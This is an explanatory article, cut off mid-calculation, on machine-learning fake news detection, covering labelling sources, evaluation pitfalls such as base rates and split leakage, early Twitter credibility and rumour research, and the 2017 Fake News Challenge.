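# Machine-learning detection of fake news: how the research changed after 2016 and what the classifiers have achieved

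## What a fake news classifier does and how it is scored

Fake news detection is a branch of machine learning that grew quickly after the US presidential election of 2016. Researchers in the field build classifiers, which are programs that learn from items already labelled fake or real and then label new ones. Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *The Challenges of Machine Learning for Trust and Safety*, reviewed 270 papers and found classifiers for articles, single claims, social-media posts, user accounts and whole websites. Among the papers that gave performance figures, about 70% reported accuracy above 80% on at least one task, and some reported nearly perfect scores. How meaningful these figures are depends mostly on where the labels came from and which items the researchers used for the test.

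### Terms and signals

Fake news is fabricated or false content presented as news. Researchers disagree about how much the definition should depend on intent. *A Survey of Fake News* (Zhou and Zafarani, 2020) gives a narrow definition, which covers only intentionally false news from a news outlet, and a broad one, which covers any false news, including posts and speeches. The broad definition fits the existing datasets better because few of them include information about the writer's intent.

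Misinformation is the wider category of false or misleading content, whether or not it looks like news. Disinformation is such content that people spread to deceive, or for money or political advantage. The European Commission, in *online disinformation*, uses "misinformation" only for cases without harmful intent, while Xiao and Mayer use the word whether or not there is harmful intent. A rumour need not be false. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (2017) defines it as circulating information whose veracity is unverified at the time of posting. Veracity means whether a claim is true, not whether people find it believable.

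Zhou and Zafarani sort detection methods by the kind of signal they use:

- Wording: the vocabulary and style of the item itself.
- Publisher: the track record of the outlet or account behind it.
- Spread: who shares it, how fast, and the shape of the cascade, the tree of shares and reshares.
- Outside evidence: documents that a program retrieves and compares with the claim.

Wording is the easiest evidence to collect because it requires only the text. The reason to expect it to work is a hypothesis from forensic psychology that accounts of real experience differ in style and quality from invented ones. Psychologists developed this idea for witness statements, and Zhou and Zafarani say it still needs to be tested on news. Human readers are poor at judging deception, distinguishing it from truth only 54% of the time across more than 100 experiments.

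### One article through the pipeline

In September 2018 the *Daily Mail* reported that Roy Moore, a defeated candidate for the US Senate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) uses the story as an example, which is useful to follow because the report was accurate.

Researchers first collect articles in bulk. For the NELA-GT series of news datasets, they use a script that downloads whatever a fixed list of outlets publishes. Gruppi, Horne and Adali (2022), in *NELA-GT-2022*, ran theirs twice a day for a year and gathered 1,778,361 articles from 361 outlets. That is too many to check individually, so each article is labeled according to a rating of its outlet. *NELA-GT-2019* (2020) treats an outlet as unreliable if Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news publishers, scores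 its factual reporting "low" or "very low", or flags it for conspiracy or pseudoscience. The website gave the *Daily Mail* a "low" score, so the Moore story is labeled unreliable.

Next the text has to become numbers. Take two headlines, "Senator sues comedian" and "Senator praises budget". A plain word count turns the "sues" headline into a 1 for each of its three words and a 0 for every other word in the collection. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, then gives rarer words more weight. In the version that Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, sets out, a word found in $df$ of $N$ documents gets the weight

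$$\mathrm{idf} = \ln\frac{1+N}{1+df} + 1.$$

"Senator" is in both headlines and gets $\ln(3/3)+1 = 1$. "Sues" is in one and gets $\ln(3/2)+1 \approx 1.41$. With two documents the gap is small, but with Verma's 27,177 training articles a word found in half of them gets about 1.7 and a word found in only five gets about 9.4. (Verma also dampens repeated words and rescales each article so that long ones do not dominate.)

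Counting single words loses their order, so "Comedian sues senator" and "Senator sues comedian" produce the same numbers. Verma's pipeline also counts pairs of adjacent words, which separates the two headlines, but neither kind of count can show whether anybody filed a lawsuit.

Training comes next. A common choice is logistic regression, which gives every word a weight and turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1:

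$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the article's list of TF-IDF values, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that articles labelled fake score close to 1 and the others close to 0. The program flags an article if its score is above a chosen threshold, which is usually 0.5 by default. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more fake articles.

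All of this must be done without the test articles. Verma puts 70% of the articles into a training set, 10% into a validation set for choosing among candidate models, and 20% into a test set that is not used until the end. Even the document frequencies in the formula above come only from the training articles. Otherwise information about the test set would leak into the program, and the score would be too high.

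Suppose the Moore story is in the test set and the classifier gives it a score of 0.8. The program flags the story, and because its label is "unreliable", the test counts this as a correct detection even though the story was true.

### What a label records

Publisher-level labels give every article from an outlet the same answer. Lazer, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *The science of fake news*, define fake news by the publisher's intent and editorial process, and under that definition the publisher is the right thing to judge. Judging publishers also spares researchers what they call the "morass" of assessing every story. But such a label records an outlet's reputation, which can rest on criteria that have no direct bearing on whether a particular story is true. The criteria listed in *NELA-GT-2018* (2019) include whether an outlet clearly labels its advertising and whether it separates news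 from opinion. Bondielli and Marcelloni (2019), in *A Survey on Fake News and Rumour Detection Techniques*, warn against inferring veracity from the source alone, partly because reputable outlets also publish false stories, by mistake or in a rush.

A fact-checker's verdict is much closer to veracity. Journalists at a site such as PolitiFact investigate one claim and publish a grade. PolitiFact's scale runs from "true" through four intermediate grades to "pants on fire", so researchers who want two classes have to split it somewhere in the middle. Fact-checking is slow, so these datasets are small. They also contain only claims that a fact-checker thought worth checking, which affects the patterns in the data. In FakeNewsNet, a dataset built from fact-checking sites, Zhou and colleagues found that the words most indicative of unreliable news were mostly the names of celebrities, because one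 of those sites checks celebrity gossip.

The remaining source is crowd workers, members of the public who rate items online. Kuntur, Wróblewska and colleagues (2025), in *Fake News Detection*, list the scales in use, including the CREDBANK dataset's five-point scale from "certainly inaccurate" to "certainly accurate". Crowds are cheaper than experts and can rate more items. But unless the raters look for evidence, their ratings record how believable they found a claim.

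### BERT and its relatives

Many classifiers in the literature start from a language model instead of word counts. The model is most often BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, or a descendant such as RoBERTa (the same design, trained longer on more text) or DistilBERT (a smaller copy). The developers first train the model to fill in missing words in a very large body of ordinary text. Other researchers then fine-tune it by training it for a few more rounds on labelled articles, so that it outputs a class. The model's representation of a word depends on the words around it, which is not true of a word count.

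These models are small by the standards of 2026 but still common in detection research. They take a limited stretch of text, up to 512 word fragments in the RoBERTa tests of Zhou and colleagues, so the end of a long article is cut off. Their scores can also vary with random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples, which a number called the seed controls. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained each model 100 times with different seeds on three tasks, one of them fake news detection. In 9 of 11 combinations of task and language model, the standard deviation of the F1 score was above 0.075. Researchers in the field have treated gains of less than 0.02 as progress. Yuan and Zobel did not tune the models, which may have widened the spread, but a single reported score from such a model still deserves some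 suspicion.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier gets right. The other common measures separate its two kinds of error. With "fake" as the class to detect:

- Precision is the share of flagged items that are fake.
- Recall is the share of fakes that the classifier flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If 1% of items are fake and a program flags everything, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.01. The ordinary average of these is about 0.5, but the F1 is about 0.02.

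AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate, and it does not depend on choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random fake item gets a higher score than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A detector that is right on 95% of fake posts and 95% of real ones would catch 475 fakes and raise 25 false alarms on a test set of 500 fakes and 500 real posts. Its precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.95. On a million posts of which 1% are fake, the same detector would catch 9,500 fakes but raise 49,500 false alarms, so its precision would fall to about 0.16.

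| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake posts | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Real posts | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |

Of the 59,000 flagged posts, about 16% are fake. Recall is still 0.95, but F1 has dropped to 0.28. Accuracy is 95%, lower than the 99% that a program would score by never flagging anything. The AUC is unchanged because it does not depend on how common fakes are. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of real posts.

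The share of fakes in the material is the base rate, and it enters precision directly. Writing $\pi$ for the base rate, TPR for recall and FPR for the share of real items wrongly flagged,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

This is textbook probability, but people can rarely check it on real detections because they seldom know which ones are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) were able to check it in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. Their detector scanned stock-index futures prices for sudden jumps in order to find economic announcements, and official records showed which announcements were real. Where every candidate date had an announcement, precision was 100%. Where about one in ten did, precision was 18.3%, compared with the 17.7% predicted by the formula. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) includes a similar calculation for detectors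 of AI-generated images. At a base rate of 1%, one detector would have a precision of 57%, and an ensemble of several detectors only 13%, because the ensemble's false-alarm rate was 9.4 times as high.

Whether 16% is bad depends on what happens to the flagged posts. If a platform deletes them automatically, it deletes five legitimate posts for every fake. If human reviewers check them, the detector helps by cutting a million posts to 59,000 while keeping nearly all the fakes, though that is still a lot to review.

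### Random and disjoint splits

The calculation for the million posts assumed that the detector would be as good on them as it was in the test. Whether that is true depends on how the researchers divided their data. In a random split, they shuffle all the articles and set some aside for testing, so articles from the same outlet or about the same event end up in both the training and the test data. In a disjoint split, they separate the articles by publisher, topic or event, so that no publisher, for example, appears in both.

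Zhou and colleagues tried both kinds of split on NELA articles from 2018, with equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles. RoBERTa reached 96.9% accuracy on a random split, but averaged 80.4% over five splits in which no outlet in the evaluation data had appeared in training. They then returned to the random split and reassigned each outlet's label at random, so that the labels had no connection to the outlets' reporting. RoBERTa still scored 95.0%, which it could only do by identifying each article's outlet and applying the label learned for it. This does not prove that RoBERTa did the same with the real labels, but it shows that a model can score this high on the random split without learning anything about reliability.

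An outlet's house style is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but has no stable link to truth. Shortcuts do not lower the score if the test data contain them too. They fail under distribution shift, when new material differs from the training data because the publishers, topics, platform or dates have changed. A change in the base rate is also a distribution shift, and it can lower precision even for a classifier that uses no shortcuts.

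Accuracy averaged 80.4%, but it ranged from below 60% to above 90% depending on which outlets were in the evaluation data. RoBERTa did best on outlets that resembled training outlets with the same label. Zhou and colleagues expect newly founded unreliable sites to look different from the old ones, which would put real-world accuracy towards the lower end of that range.

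## Credibility on Twitter before 2016: posts as citizen reporting

The NELA datasets rely on ratings of publishers, but before 2016 most computer scientists who studied news on social media were more interested in reports from everyone else. Zubiaga (2018), in *Mining Social Media for Newsgathering*, reviews this work and calls Twitter a "gold mine" for journalists because anyone at the scene of an event could post what they saw. Twitter earned this reputation early on, when a plane landed on the Hudson River in New York in 2009 and during the Arab Spring of 2011. Hermida, Lewis and Zamith (2014), in *Sourcing the Arab Spring*, analysed the sources that Andy Carvin of the US broadcaster NPR cited on Twitter during those uprisings and found that non-elite voices outnumbered elite ones.

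The volume of posts made them difficult to use. Posts about a big event arrive at hundreds or thousands a minute, and most are chatter or repetition. So researchers wrote programs to spot new events, find witnesses, summarise the stream and check what people were claiming. They knew that some reports were false, but checking them was only one of these tasks.

### Finding events and witnesses

TwitInfo, an early dashboard for journalists, used a simple method to detect events. It counted the tweets about a subject in each minute. When the count rose far enough above the running average, the program marked a peak and treated it as a new development. Summaries of football matches worked in much the same way, since a jump in the word "goal" nearly always means a goal. Breaking news is harder to detect because nobody knows the vocabulary in advance. Counting also favours widely discussed subjects,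 and the developers of CityBeat, a dashboard for local news, encountered this problem when they tried the dashboard in several newsrooms.

Few tweets about a crisis come from witnesses; in one collection that Zubiaga cites, the share was only about 0.3%. Nicholas Diakopoulos, Munmun De Choudhury and Mor Naaman built a tool called Seriously Rapid Source Review to help find them, and tested it on the 2011 England riots. It sorted accounts into organisations, journalists or bloggers, and ordinary people, marked likely eyewitnesses, and showed where each user's contacts lived. According to iRevolution's *Rapidly Verifying the Credibility of Information Sources on Twitter*, journalists who tried the tool found the information about contacts especially useful. One would have given immediate attention to a user with half their friends in the disaster area.

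Zubiaga gives the classifier's precision as 0.89 and its recall as 0.32, meaning that nearly nine in ten of its picks were right but it missed about two thirds of the people it was meant to find. The developers considered this acceptable because journalists want some sources they can be highly certain of and don't need to find them all. Missing two thirds would be a serious failure for a program meant to keep false posts off a platform.

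Even this precision of 0.89 would be hard to keep in an unfiltered stream. With a base rate of 0.3% and a recall of 0.32, a classifier could wrongly flag only about one non-witness in 7,500. Zubiaga found that nobody had yet tried to pick out eyewitnesses in such a stream.

The news agency Reuters combined most of these jobs in one system. *Reuters Tracer* (Liu, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2017) describes how the system processes more than 12 million tweets a day, groups them into stories and estimates each story's newsworthiness and veracity. Nieman Lab's *Reuters built its own algorithmic prediction tool* (2016) lists some of the 40 factors in the veracity score, such as whether the account is verified, how many followers the people reporting the news have, and whether the tweets contain links or images. The system rates a tweet written entirely in capital letters as less likely to be true.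 It gave Reuters a head start of eight minutes on the 2016 Brussels bombings and 15 minutes on a bombing in Chelsea, New York.

The Reuters tool worked best on what Reg Chua, a Reuters editor, called "witnessable events", such as bombings and natural disasters, which many people see and photograph at once. An invented story about a politician has no such witnesses' accounts to compare it with. Reuters first spoke publicly about the tool on 30 November 2016, three weeks after the US election.

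Some journalism researchers had doubts about automated checking. Schifferes and Newman argued in *Verifying News on the Social Web* that no single tool could verify social media, because journalists need different things for different stories. In *Social Media Surveillance and News Work*, Thurman found that journalists thought monitoring apps could help with verification, but also found signs that journalists might come to rely on the apps too much.

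### Predicting what people believe

Reuters drew some of its factors from academic research on verifying posts. Much of that research goes back to *Information Credibility on Twitter* (2011), by Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete, who became interested in the problem after the Chilean earthquake of February 2010. In the first hours official information was scarce, and false rumours on Twitter added to the confusion. But users were also sometimes ahead of the government, reporting a tsunami at Iloca and Duao while the authorities were still ignoring it.

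In a 2013 follow-up, *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media*, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete examined seven reports from the earthquake that proved true and seven rumours that proved false. They sorted the tweets about each by whether they affirmed, denied or questioned it, and found a difference that looked usable by a program. Of these tweets, 97% affirmed the true reports, while for the false rumours 32% affirmed, 54% denied and 14% questioned them.

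The response varied considerably between rumours, though. Of the 836 denials, 605 were about a single rumour, a tsunami warning for Valparaíso. Without that rumour, 52% of the tweets about false rumours affirmed them and 26% denied them. A false rumour of looting in parts of Santiago drew 218 affirming tweets and two denials, which is close to the pattern for a true report. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* cites ratios of supporting to debunking tweets of 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1 for three false rumours after the Boston Marathon bombings of 2013.

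For the 2011 study, Castillo and colleagues collected tweets with Twitter Monitor, a program that detects sudden rises in the use of particular groups of words. It found more than 2,500 of these bursts over two months. For each burst, they grouped the matching tweets from a two-day window around the peak into a "topic", and the classifiers judged whole topics rather than single tweets.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labeled the topics in two rounds. In the first, seven workers looked at ten tweets from a topic and decided whether most of them spread news or were just chat. A label counted only if at least five of the seven agreed. Of 383 topics, 113 were labeled news and 134 chat, and too few workers agreed on the other 136. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole collection, where it identified 747 news topics.

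In the second round, seven workers rated how credible each news topic was. As in the first round, they saw ten tweets and a short description, and five had to agree. A preliminary version of this round failed because workers called almost everything "likely to be true". The researchers removed that option, which left "almost certainly true", "likely to be false", "almost certainly false" and "I can't decide". Workers then rated 306 topics "almost certainly true", 237 "likely to be false" and 65 "almost certainly false". The researchers left out the remaining 139 topics, which were ambiguous.

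The classifier's negative class had 302 topics, 237 of which were labeled only "likely to be false". Workers had no "likely true" option, and presumably would have chosen it for some of these topics. The task did not require them to find out whether the event had happened, so the classifier learned from labels that record whether workers believed a topic. Castillo and colleagues defined credibility as believability, and wrote that they "do not focus specifically on detecting willful deception".

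They described each topic with four groups of features:

- Message features, such as a tweet's length, its question marks and links, and its positive and negative words.
- User features, such as the age of the account, its followers and how many tweets it had posted before.
- Topic features, which are mostly averages of the message and user features over all the tweets, such as the share that contain a link.
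- Propagation features, such as the depth of the tree of retweets and the size of its largest level.

The best classifier was a decision tree, which classifies a topic through a series of threshold tests. To build the tree, the learning algorithm finds the feature and cut-off that best separate the two classes, splits the topics there, and repeats the search within each group. The first test was the share of tweets with a link, and people tended to doubt topics without links. Negative sentiment words were also near the top of the tree and were associated with believed topics, perhaps because so much real news is bad. Believed topics tended to come from users who had already posted a lot, and to have many retweets.

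Castillo and colleagues trained the decision tree on two thirds of the topics and tested it on the remaining third, three times. It classified 86% of the topics correctly. Their abstract gives precision and recall of 70% to 80%, which matches the results of the trees they built from one subset of features at a time. User features alone gave 73% accuracy. The best subset gave 79% with four features, which measure how far one link, hashtag, mention or author dominates the topic.

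### The 2013 follow-up

The same researchers got a weaker credibility result when they redesigned the experiment in 2013. They used a smaller set of topics, 152 credible and 136 not credible, and tested each topic with a model trained on all the others. Accuracy fell to about 62%, with an AUC of 0.64. Calling every topic credible would have been right 53% of the time. The researchers suggested that dividing topics into credible and not credible may not be realistic.

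The classifier that separated news from chat also did worse, scoring 80% instead of 89%, even though it now chose between two classes instead of three. The 2011 method may partly explain this drop. The researchers had resampled their data with replacement to three times its original size. If they did this before dividing the topics for testing, copies of the same topic ended up in both the training and test data, which would have raised the 2011 score.

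They also tested whether the models would transfer to another language and to a crisis, by training them on the English topics with only language-independent features and applying them to Spanish tweets from the Chilean earthquake. Graduate students and the researchers themselves labelled these tweets, this time separating confirmed truths from false rumours. The AUC for credibility was 0.82, higher than on the English data, but the test had only 30 news clusters, three of them false. The model identified one of the three and wrongly flagged one true cluster, so it was right on 27 of 30, the same result as labelling every cluster credible.

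Later researchers reused the 2011 features to classify veracity, and *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* describes several studies that used them as a baseline. The survey also warns against crowdsourced veracity labels, because crowd workers tend to judge inaccurate information as true.

### PHEME: rumours during breaking news

PHEME, a European research project that began in 2014, had journalists do the labelling. Its researchers divided the work on a rumour into four steps. *Is Dynamic Rumor Detection on social media Viable?* (2021) describes one of their cases, in which a Twitter user posted on 12 October 2014 that the AC Milan footballer Michael Essien had caught Ebola, a claim Essien later denied.

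1. Rumour detection: a classifier marks the post as unverified information.
2. Rumour tracking: a program collects other posts about Essien and Ebola and discards unrelated ones.
3. Stance classification: a second classifier labels each of these posts as supporting, denying, querying or just commenting on the claim.
4. Veracity classification: a final classifier uses the posts and their stances to call the rumour true, false or still unverified.

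The third step builds on Castillo and colleagues' observation from Chile that people deny and question false rumours more often than true reports.

Earlier researchers had usually built datasets by searching for rumours they already knew about. Someone studying the England riots could search for "London Eye fire", but would miss any rumour they had not heard of. In *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and Procter (2016) instead had journalists tell them when a promising story broke, then started collecting every tweet with its main keywords. Once the story was over, the journalists read a timeline of the most retweeted posts and marked each one as a rumour or not. This produced 5,802 labelled tweets from five events, 1,972 of them rumours. Researchers still use the data, but it leaves out posts that few people shared. *ISBC*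 (2026), which uses it, gives the entry threshold as 100 retweets for four of the events and 25 for the fifth.

In *All-in-one*, Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018) released a larger version with nine events and a journalist's verdict on every rumour. To see how much the journalists' expertise mattered, one of the three researchers also labelled the rumour stories from the five largest events and agreed with the journalists on only 60–65% of them.

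| Event | Rumours | True | False | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney siege | 522 | 382 | 86 | 54 |
| Ottawa shooting | 470 | 329 | 72 | 69 |
| Charlie Hebdo | 458 | 193 | 116 | 149 |
| Ferguson | 284 | 10 | 8 | 266 |
| Germanwings crash | 238 | 94 | 111 | 33 |
| Prince in Toronto | 229 | 0 | 222 | 7 |
| Putin missing | 126 | 0 | 9 | 117 |
| Gurlitt | 61 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| Essien and Ebola | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

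The labels are very uneven across events. Nearly all the Ferguson rumours stayed unverified, while most of those from Sydney were true. A program that gave each rumour its event's most common label would be right on 70% of the rumours, compared with 44% for one that called every rumour true. The event is therefore a strong shortcut when rumours are split randomly between training and testing. Kochkina and colleagues kept classifiers from using it by training on all the events but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each event.

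The PHEME data also give some idea of how much belief and truth differ. The share of tweets with links was the first test in the 2011 decision tree. *PHEMEPlus* (2022), which adds evidence from the web to the PHEME rumours, cites earlier work that found links in 55% of true rumours, 48% of false ones and 48% of unverified ones. The two studies count links differently, but a gap of seven percentage points is little help to a classifier.

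For rumour detection, the main earlier method searched for tweets with phrases such as "is this true?". Its precision was 52% on one dataset and 28% on another, and it could find only rumours that somebody had openly questioned. Zubiaga and colleagues used a conditional random field, which labels tweets in order, so that earlier tweets can affect the label of the next. For example, a report of a gunman on the loose is easier to recognise as a rumour if earlier tweets show that nobody has identified the attacker. On their five events, the model improved F1 by nearly 40% over the best baseline.

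Veracity proved harder to predict. In 2017 the organisers of RumourEval, a public competition, released 325 Twitter threads labelled for stance and veracity. Only 28 were in the test set, and *Rumor Stance Classification in Online Social Networks* (2022) reports that 20 of those were about events also in the training data. The best veracity system combined word counts with the proportions of supporting, denying and querying replies. It classified 15 of the 28 threads correctly, an accuracy of 0.536. Kochkina and colleagues rebuilt it with a better stance classifier and got one more thread right, for an accuracy of 0.570.

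*Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* (2020) shows how much a classifier's score can depend on whether it was trained on the same events it is tested on. Its neural network, which reads a rumour together with its replies, had an F-score of 77.4 on the PHEME dataset when the data was split randomly into training and test sets, but 39.9 when the two sets covered different events.

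## The Fake News Challenge and the change of question after 2016

Programs like PHEME's were meant to help people produce news. Zubiaga divides news work into gathering, production and dissemination, and puts the tools for finding events, witnesses and rumours in the gathering stage. After the US presidential election of November 2016, many computer scientists turned to dissemination and asked whether a program could recognise false articles already circulating. In December two AI entrepreneurs, Dean Pomerleau and Delip Rao, opened a public competition to build such a program. By February 2017 they had decided that nobody could build one yet, and had changed the task.

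### What Americans saw in 2016

*Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2017) summarises the reporting that caused alarm about fake news. The journalist Craig Silverman found that the most popular fake stories were shared more on Facebook than the most popular mainstream ones, and that the most discussed fake stories tended to favour Donald Trump over Hillary Clinton. Some commentators concluded that Trump would have lost without fake news.

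Because share counts don't measure how many people read a story, the two economists tried to estimate exposure. They started with 156 election stories that fact-checking sites had judged false in the three months before the vote. Facebook users shared the 115 pro-Trump stories 30 million times and the 41 pro-Clinton stories 7.6 million times. At 20 page visits per share, the upper end of the ratios then available, this comes to 760 million visits, or about three per American adult. Web traffic data gave a lower figure of 0.64 visits per adult, based on 159 million visits to a list of fake news sites in the month of the election.

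Allcott and Gentzkow also surveyed 1,200 people. About 15% recalled seeing each of 14 major fake headlines, but about 14% recalled headlines invented for the survey. Counting only the difference as real memory, they estimated that the average adult saw and remembered 1.14 fake stories.

These rough averages are a poor guide to heavy readers of fake news, but they suggest a low base rate. Someone who read one article a day over those three months would have read about 90, so one to three fake articles would be 1% to 3% of the total.

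### Falsity, intent and a disputed term

Allcott and Gentzkow define fake news as articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false, and could mislead readers". Kai Shu and colleagues use nearly the same definition in *Fake News Detection on Social Media*, a 2017 survey that many later detection papers cite. They treat detection as a function that returns 1 for a fake article and 0 for any other. Intentional falsehood thus became the field's official target.

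The definition is narrow. Allcott and Gentzkow exclude honest reporting mistakes, rumours that did not start with a news article, conspiracy theories, satire that few would take literally, false statements by politicians, and reports that are slanted but not false. Most PHEME rumours would therefore not count as fake news, nor would most of the political claims in LIAR, a 2017 dataset that researchers routinely use to train fake news classifiers.

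Intent is also hard to observe. In July 2016 a site called WTOE 5 News reported that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump, and Facebook users shared the story more than a million times. The site's "About" page described its content as mostly satire or fantasy, but the article had no such notice. Allcott and Gentzkow count it as fake news because readers could take it as fact, and some people in their survey did. Teenagers in the Macedonian town of Veles wrote stories favouring both candidates to earn advertising money. Some American producers of fake right-wing stories said they were left-wingers hoping to embarrass the people who shared them. A classifier that has only the text cannot tell these motives apart.

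The term "fake news" soon became a problem because politicians started using it for coverage they disliked. Bodrunova (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warns that autocratic leaders can use a vague definition as an excuse to suppress opposition media. Facebook preferred "false news" in its paper on the subject. Lazer and colleagues kept "fake news" and defined it by the publisher's process and intent. Bodrunova objects that a piece of news rarely reveals either.

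### How much changed

Four things shifted in the detection research that followed:

| | Before 2016 | After 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Journalists | Platforms, and fact-checkers |
| Unit | An event or topic and its tweets | An article or a single claim |
| Label | Mostly perceived credibility | A fact-checker's verdict or a publisher list |
| Goal | Find reports worth using | Flag reports that are false |

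The change in labels matters most for interpreting the classifiers' scores. Castillo and colleagues used labels that recorded what crowd workers believed, whereas LIAR uses PolitiFact's verdicts. Vosoughi and colleagues' 2018 study of how true and false stories spread also relies on fact-checking organisations. The break was less sharp than the table suggests, though, because PHEME's journalists were already deciding in 2014 whether rumours were true.

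Other researchers had also started on the later question before the 2016 election. In 2010 a group at Indiana University built Truthy, a system for detecting political campaigns on Twitter that posed as spontaneous grassroots opinion. In 2015 the deception researchers Victoria Rubin, Yimin Chen and Niall Conroy sorted fake news into serious fabrications, hoaxes and satire. By October 2016, a month before the election, HeroX, a website for prize competitions, was hosting a $50,000 prize for automated fact-checking. Lazer (2017), in *Google and Facebook Aren’t Fighting Fake News With the Right Weapons*, points to a 1925 *Harper's Magazine* article, "Fake News and the Public", which already blamed new communication technologies for the danger of fake news.

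The election clearly changed how many people worked on the problem and what they called it. Publication counts give only a rough idea of the timing. *Mapping Fake News Research in Digital Media* (2025) covers journals in the "communication" category of a large citation index. Its search required a term such as "fake news", "misinformation" or "unverified information" together with one such as "social media", in the title, abstract or author keywords. It found one article from 2015, seven from 2017 and 166 from 2023. The search terms did not include "rumour" or "credibility", which were common in the earlier work, so part of the growth may be a change of vocabulary. The count also leaves out computer science journals.

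*Changing landscape of fake news research on social media* (Sahid, Maleh and Ouazzane, 2024) covers 4,029 publications, selected by searching two databases across all disciplines for terms such as "fake news", "rumor detection" and "misinformation detection". The number of publications jumped between 2019 and 2020, then declined gradually until 2023. Sahid and colleagues mention COVID-19 as one possible cause of the jump. The Scopus search, which supplied most of the records, begins in 2016, so it cannot show what the election changed. It also excludes conference papers, which make up much of computer science's output.

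A third count covers only work related to transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and today's large language models. In *A Bibliometric Mapping of Transformer-Based Misinformation Detection*, Ab Rahman, Ahmad Nazri and Yaakub (2026) found 3,637 records in Scopus and reported a peak in 2019 followed by a steep decline. They almost certainly printed the yearly totals in reverse order, because the figures for 2025 show 507 cited papers out of a total of 30, which is impossible. In the opposite order, the totals rise from 5 in 2018 to 82 in 2020, 510 in 2023 and 1,303 in 2025, and no year has more cited papers than total papers. Some of this growth comes from general articles on language models, which the search also picked up, rather than from work on detection. The most cited item, for example, discusses what ChatGPT means for research and business.

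The evidence for a sudden turn in 2016 comes mainly from what researchers said they were trying to do. The large numbers of papers came later, and the pandemic and language models probably account for a good part of them.

### Why the Fake News Challenge dropped the verdict

The Fake News Challenge began with a bet, though accounts of it differ. *The Fake News Challenge Puts AI to the Test* (Fortis, 2017) describes Pomerleau as a sceptic who bet colleagues that they could not build a program to flag fake news. In *Roses are red, violets are blue, fake-news-detecting AI is fake news, too* (The Register, 2017), Pomerleau recalls expecting the job to be trivial, much like filtering spam, and admits to having been naive.

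In the first version of the Fake News Challenge, entries had to give a true-or-false flag and a confidence score for each web address. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, criticised this "boolean fakeness indicator" in a blog post. Pomerleau and Rao also talked to journalists and other machine learning experts, and came to think that a program would need a very subtle understanding of the world to reach a verdict. Some true stories depend on anonymous sources, and others are denied by officials.

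They had practical reasons too, which The Register's *Humanity needs you... to build an AI bot that can finger rotten* (2017) lists. Labelled data was scarce, mostly under copyright, and too varied to train on easily. They also expected people to contest any set of truth labels as biased. The shortage of data eased within a year or two as researchers released new datasets, but the dispute over bias continues.

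The replacement task was stance detection. The program receives a headline and the body of an article, usually from different sources, and decides whether the article agrees with the headline, disagrees with it, discusses the same topic without taking a position, or is unrelated. Pomerleau and Rao wanted to help fact-checkers see at once which outlets supported a claim and which disputed it. Lipton approved of the new version as modest but concrete.

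They still hoped to use stances to reach verdicts eventually. If several highly credible outlets ran stories disagreeing with a claim that Denmark had stopped issuing visas to Americans, a program could provisionally label the claim false. It could do the same if only one outlet of very low credibility reported that the British prime minister had resigned in disgrace. This scheme relies on publisher ratings again, since somebody has to decide which outlets are credible. It would also label a small outlet's genuine scoop false until larger outlets confirmed it.

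### The data and the scoring rule

The first major fake news competition used data from older rumour research. The organisers took 300 claims, each with 5 to 20 news articles, from Emergent, Silverman's rumour-debunking project. Emergent had summarised each article in a headline that reflected the article's stance. The organisers paired every article with every headline about the same claim, then created unrelated pairs by randomly matching articles with headlines about different claims. This produced 75,385 pairs from 2,587 articles.

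Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues (2018), in *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task*, give the example of the headline "Hundreds of Palestinians flee floods in Gaza as Israel opens dams". One article reports the evacuation and the opening of the dams as fact, so it is labelled "agree". Another attributes the story to Palestinian officials and adds Israel's denial, so it is labelled "discuss". A third begins with the denial and quotes an Israeli statement that southern Israel has no dams. It is labelled "disagree", even though its last sentence confirms that 80 families had to leave.

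The organisers used 200 of the claims for training and the other 100 for testing. They also wrote extra test items, because teams could have looked up the Emergent answers online.

The scoring rule was less successful. A system earned 0.25 points for correctly deciding whether a pair was related, and another 0.75 for identifying the stance of a related pair. The organisers meant this to keep the many unrelated pairs from dominating the score, but "discuss" was far more common among the related pairs than the other two stances.

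Suppose there are 1,000 pairs in the proportions of the full dataset, with 728 unrelated, 177 "discuss", 74 "agree" and 20 "disagree" (one is lost to rounding). The highest possible score is

$$728 \times 0.25 + 271 \times 1 = 453.$$

A program that separates related from unrelated pairs perfectly, and then answers "discuss" for every related pair, gets

$$728 \times 0.25 + 271 \times 0.25 + 177 \times 0.75 = 382.5,$$

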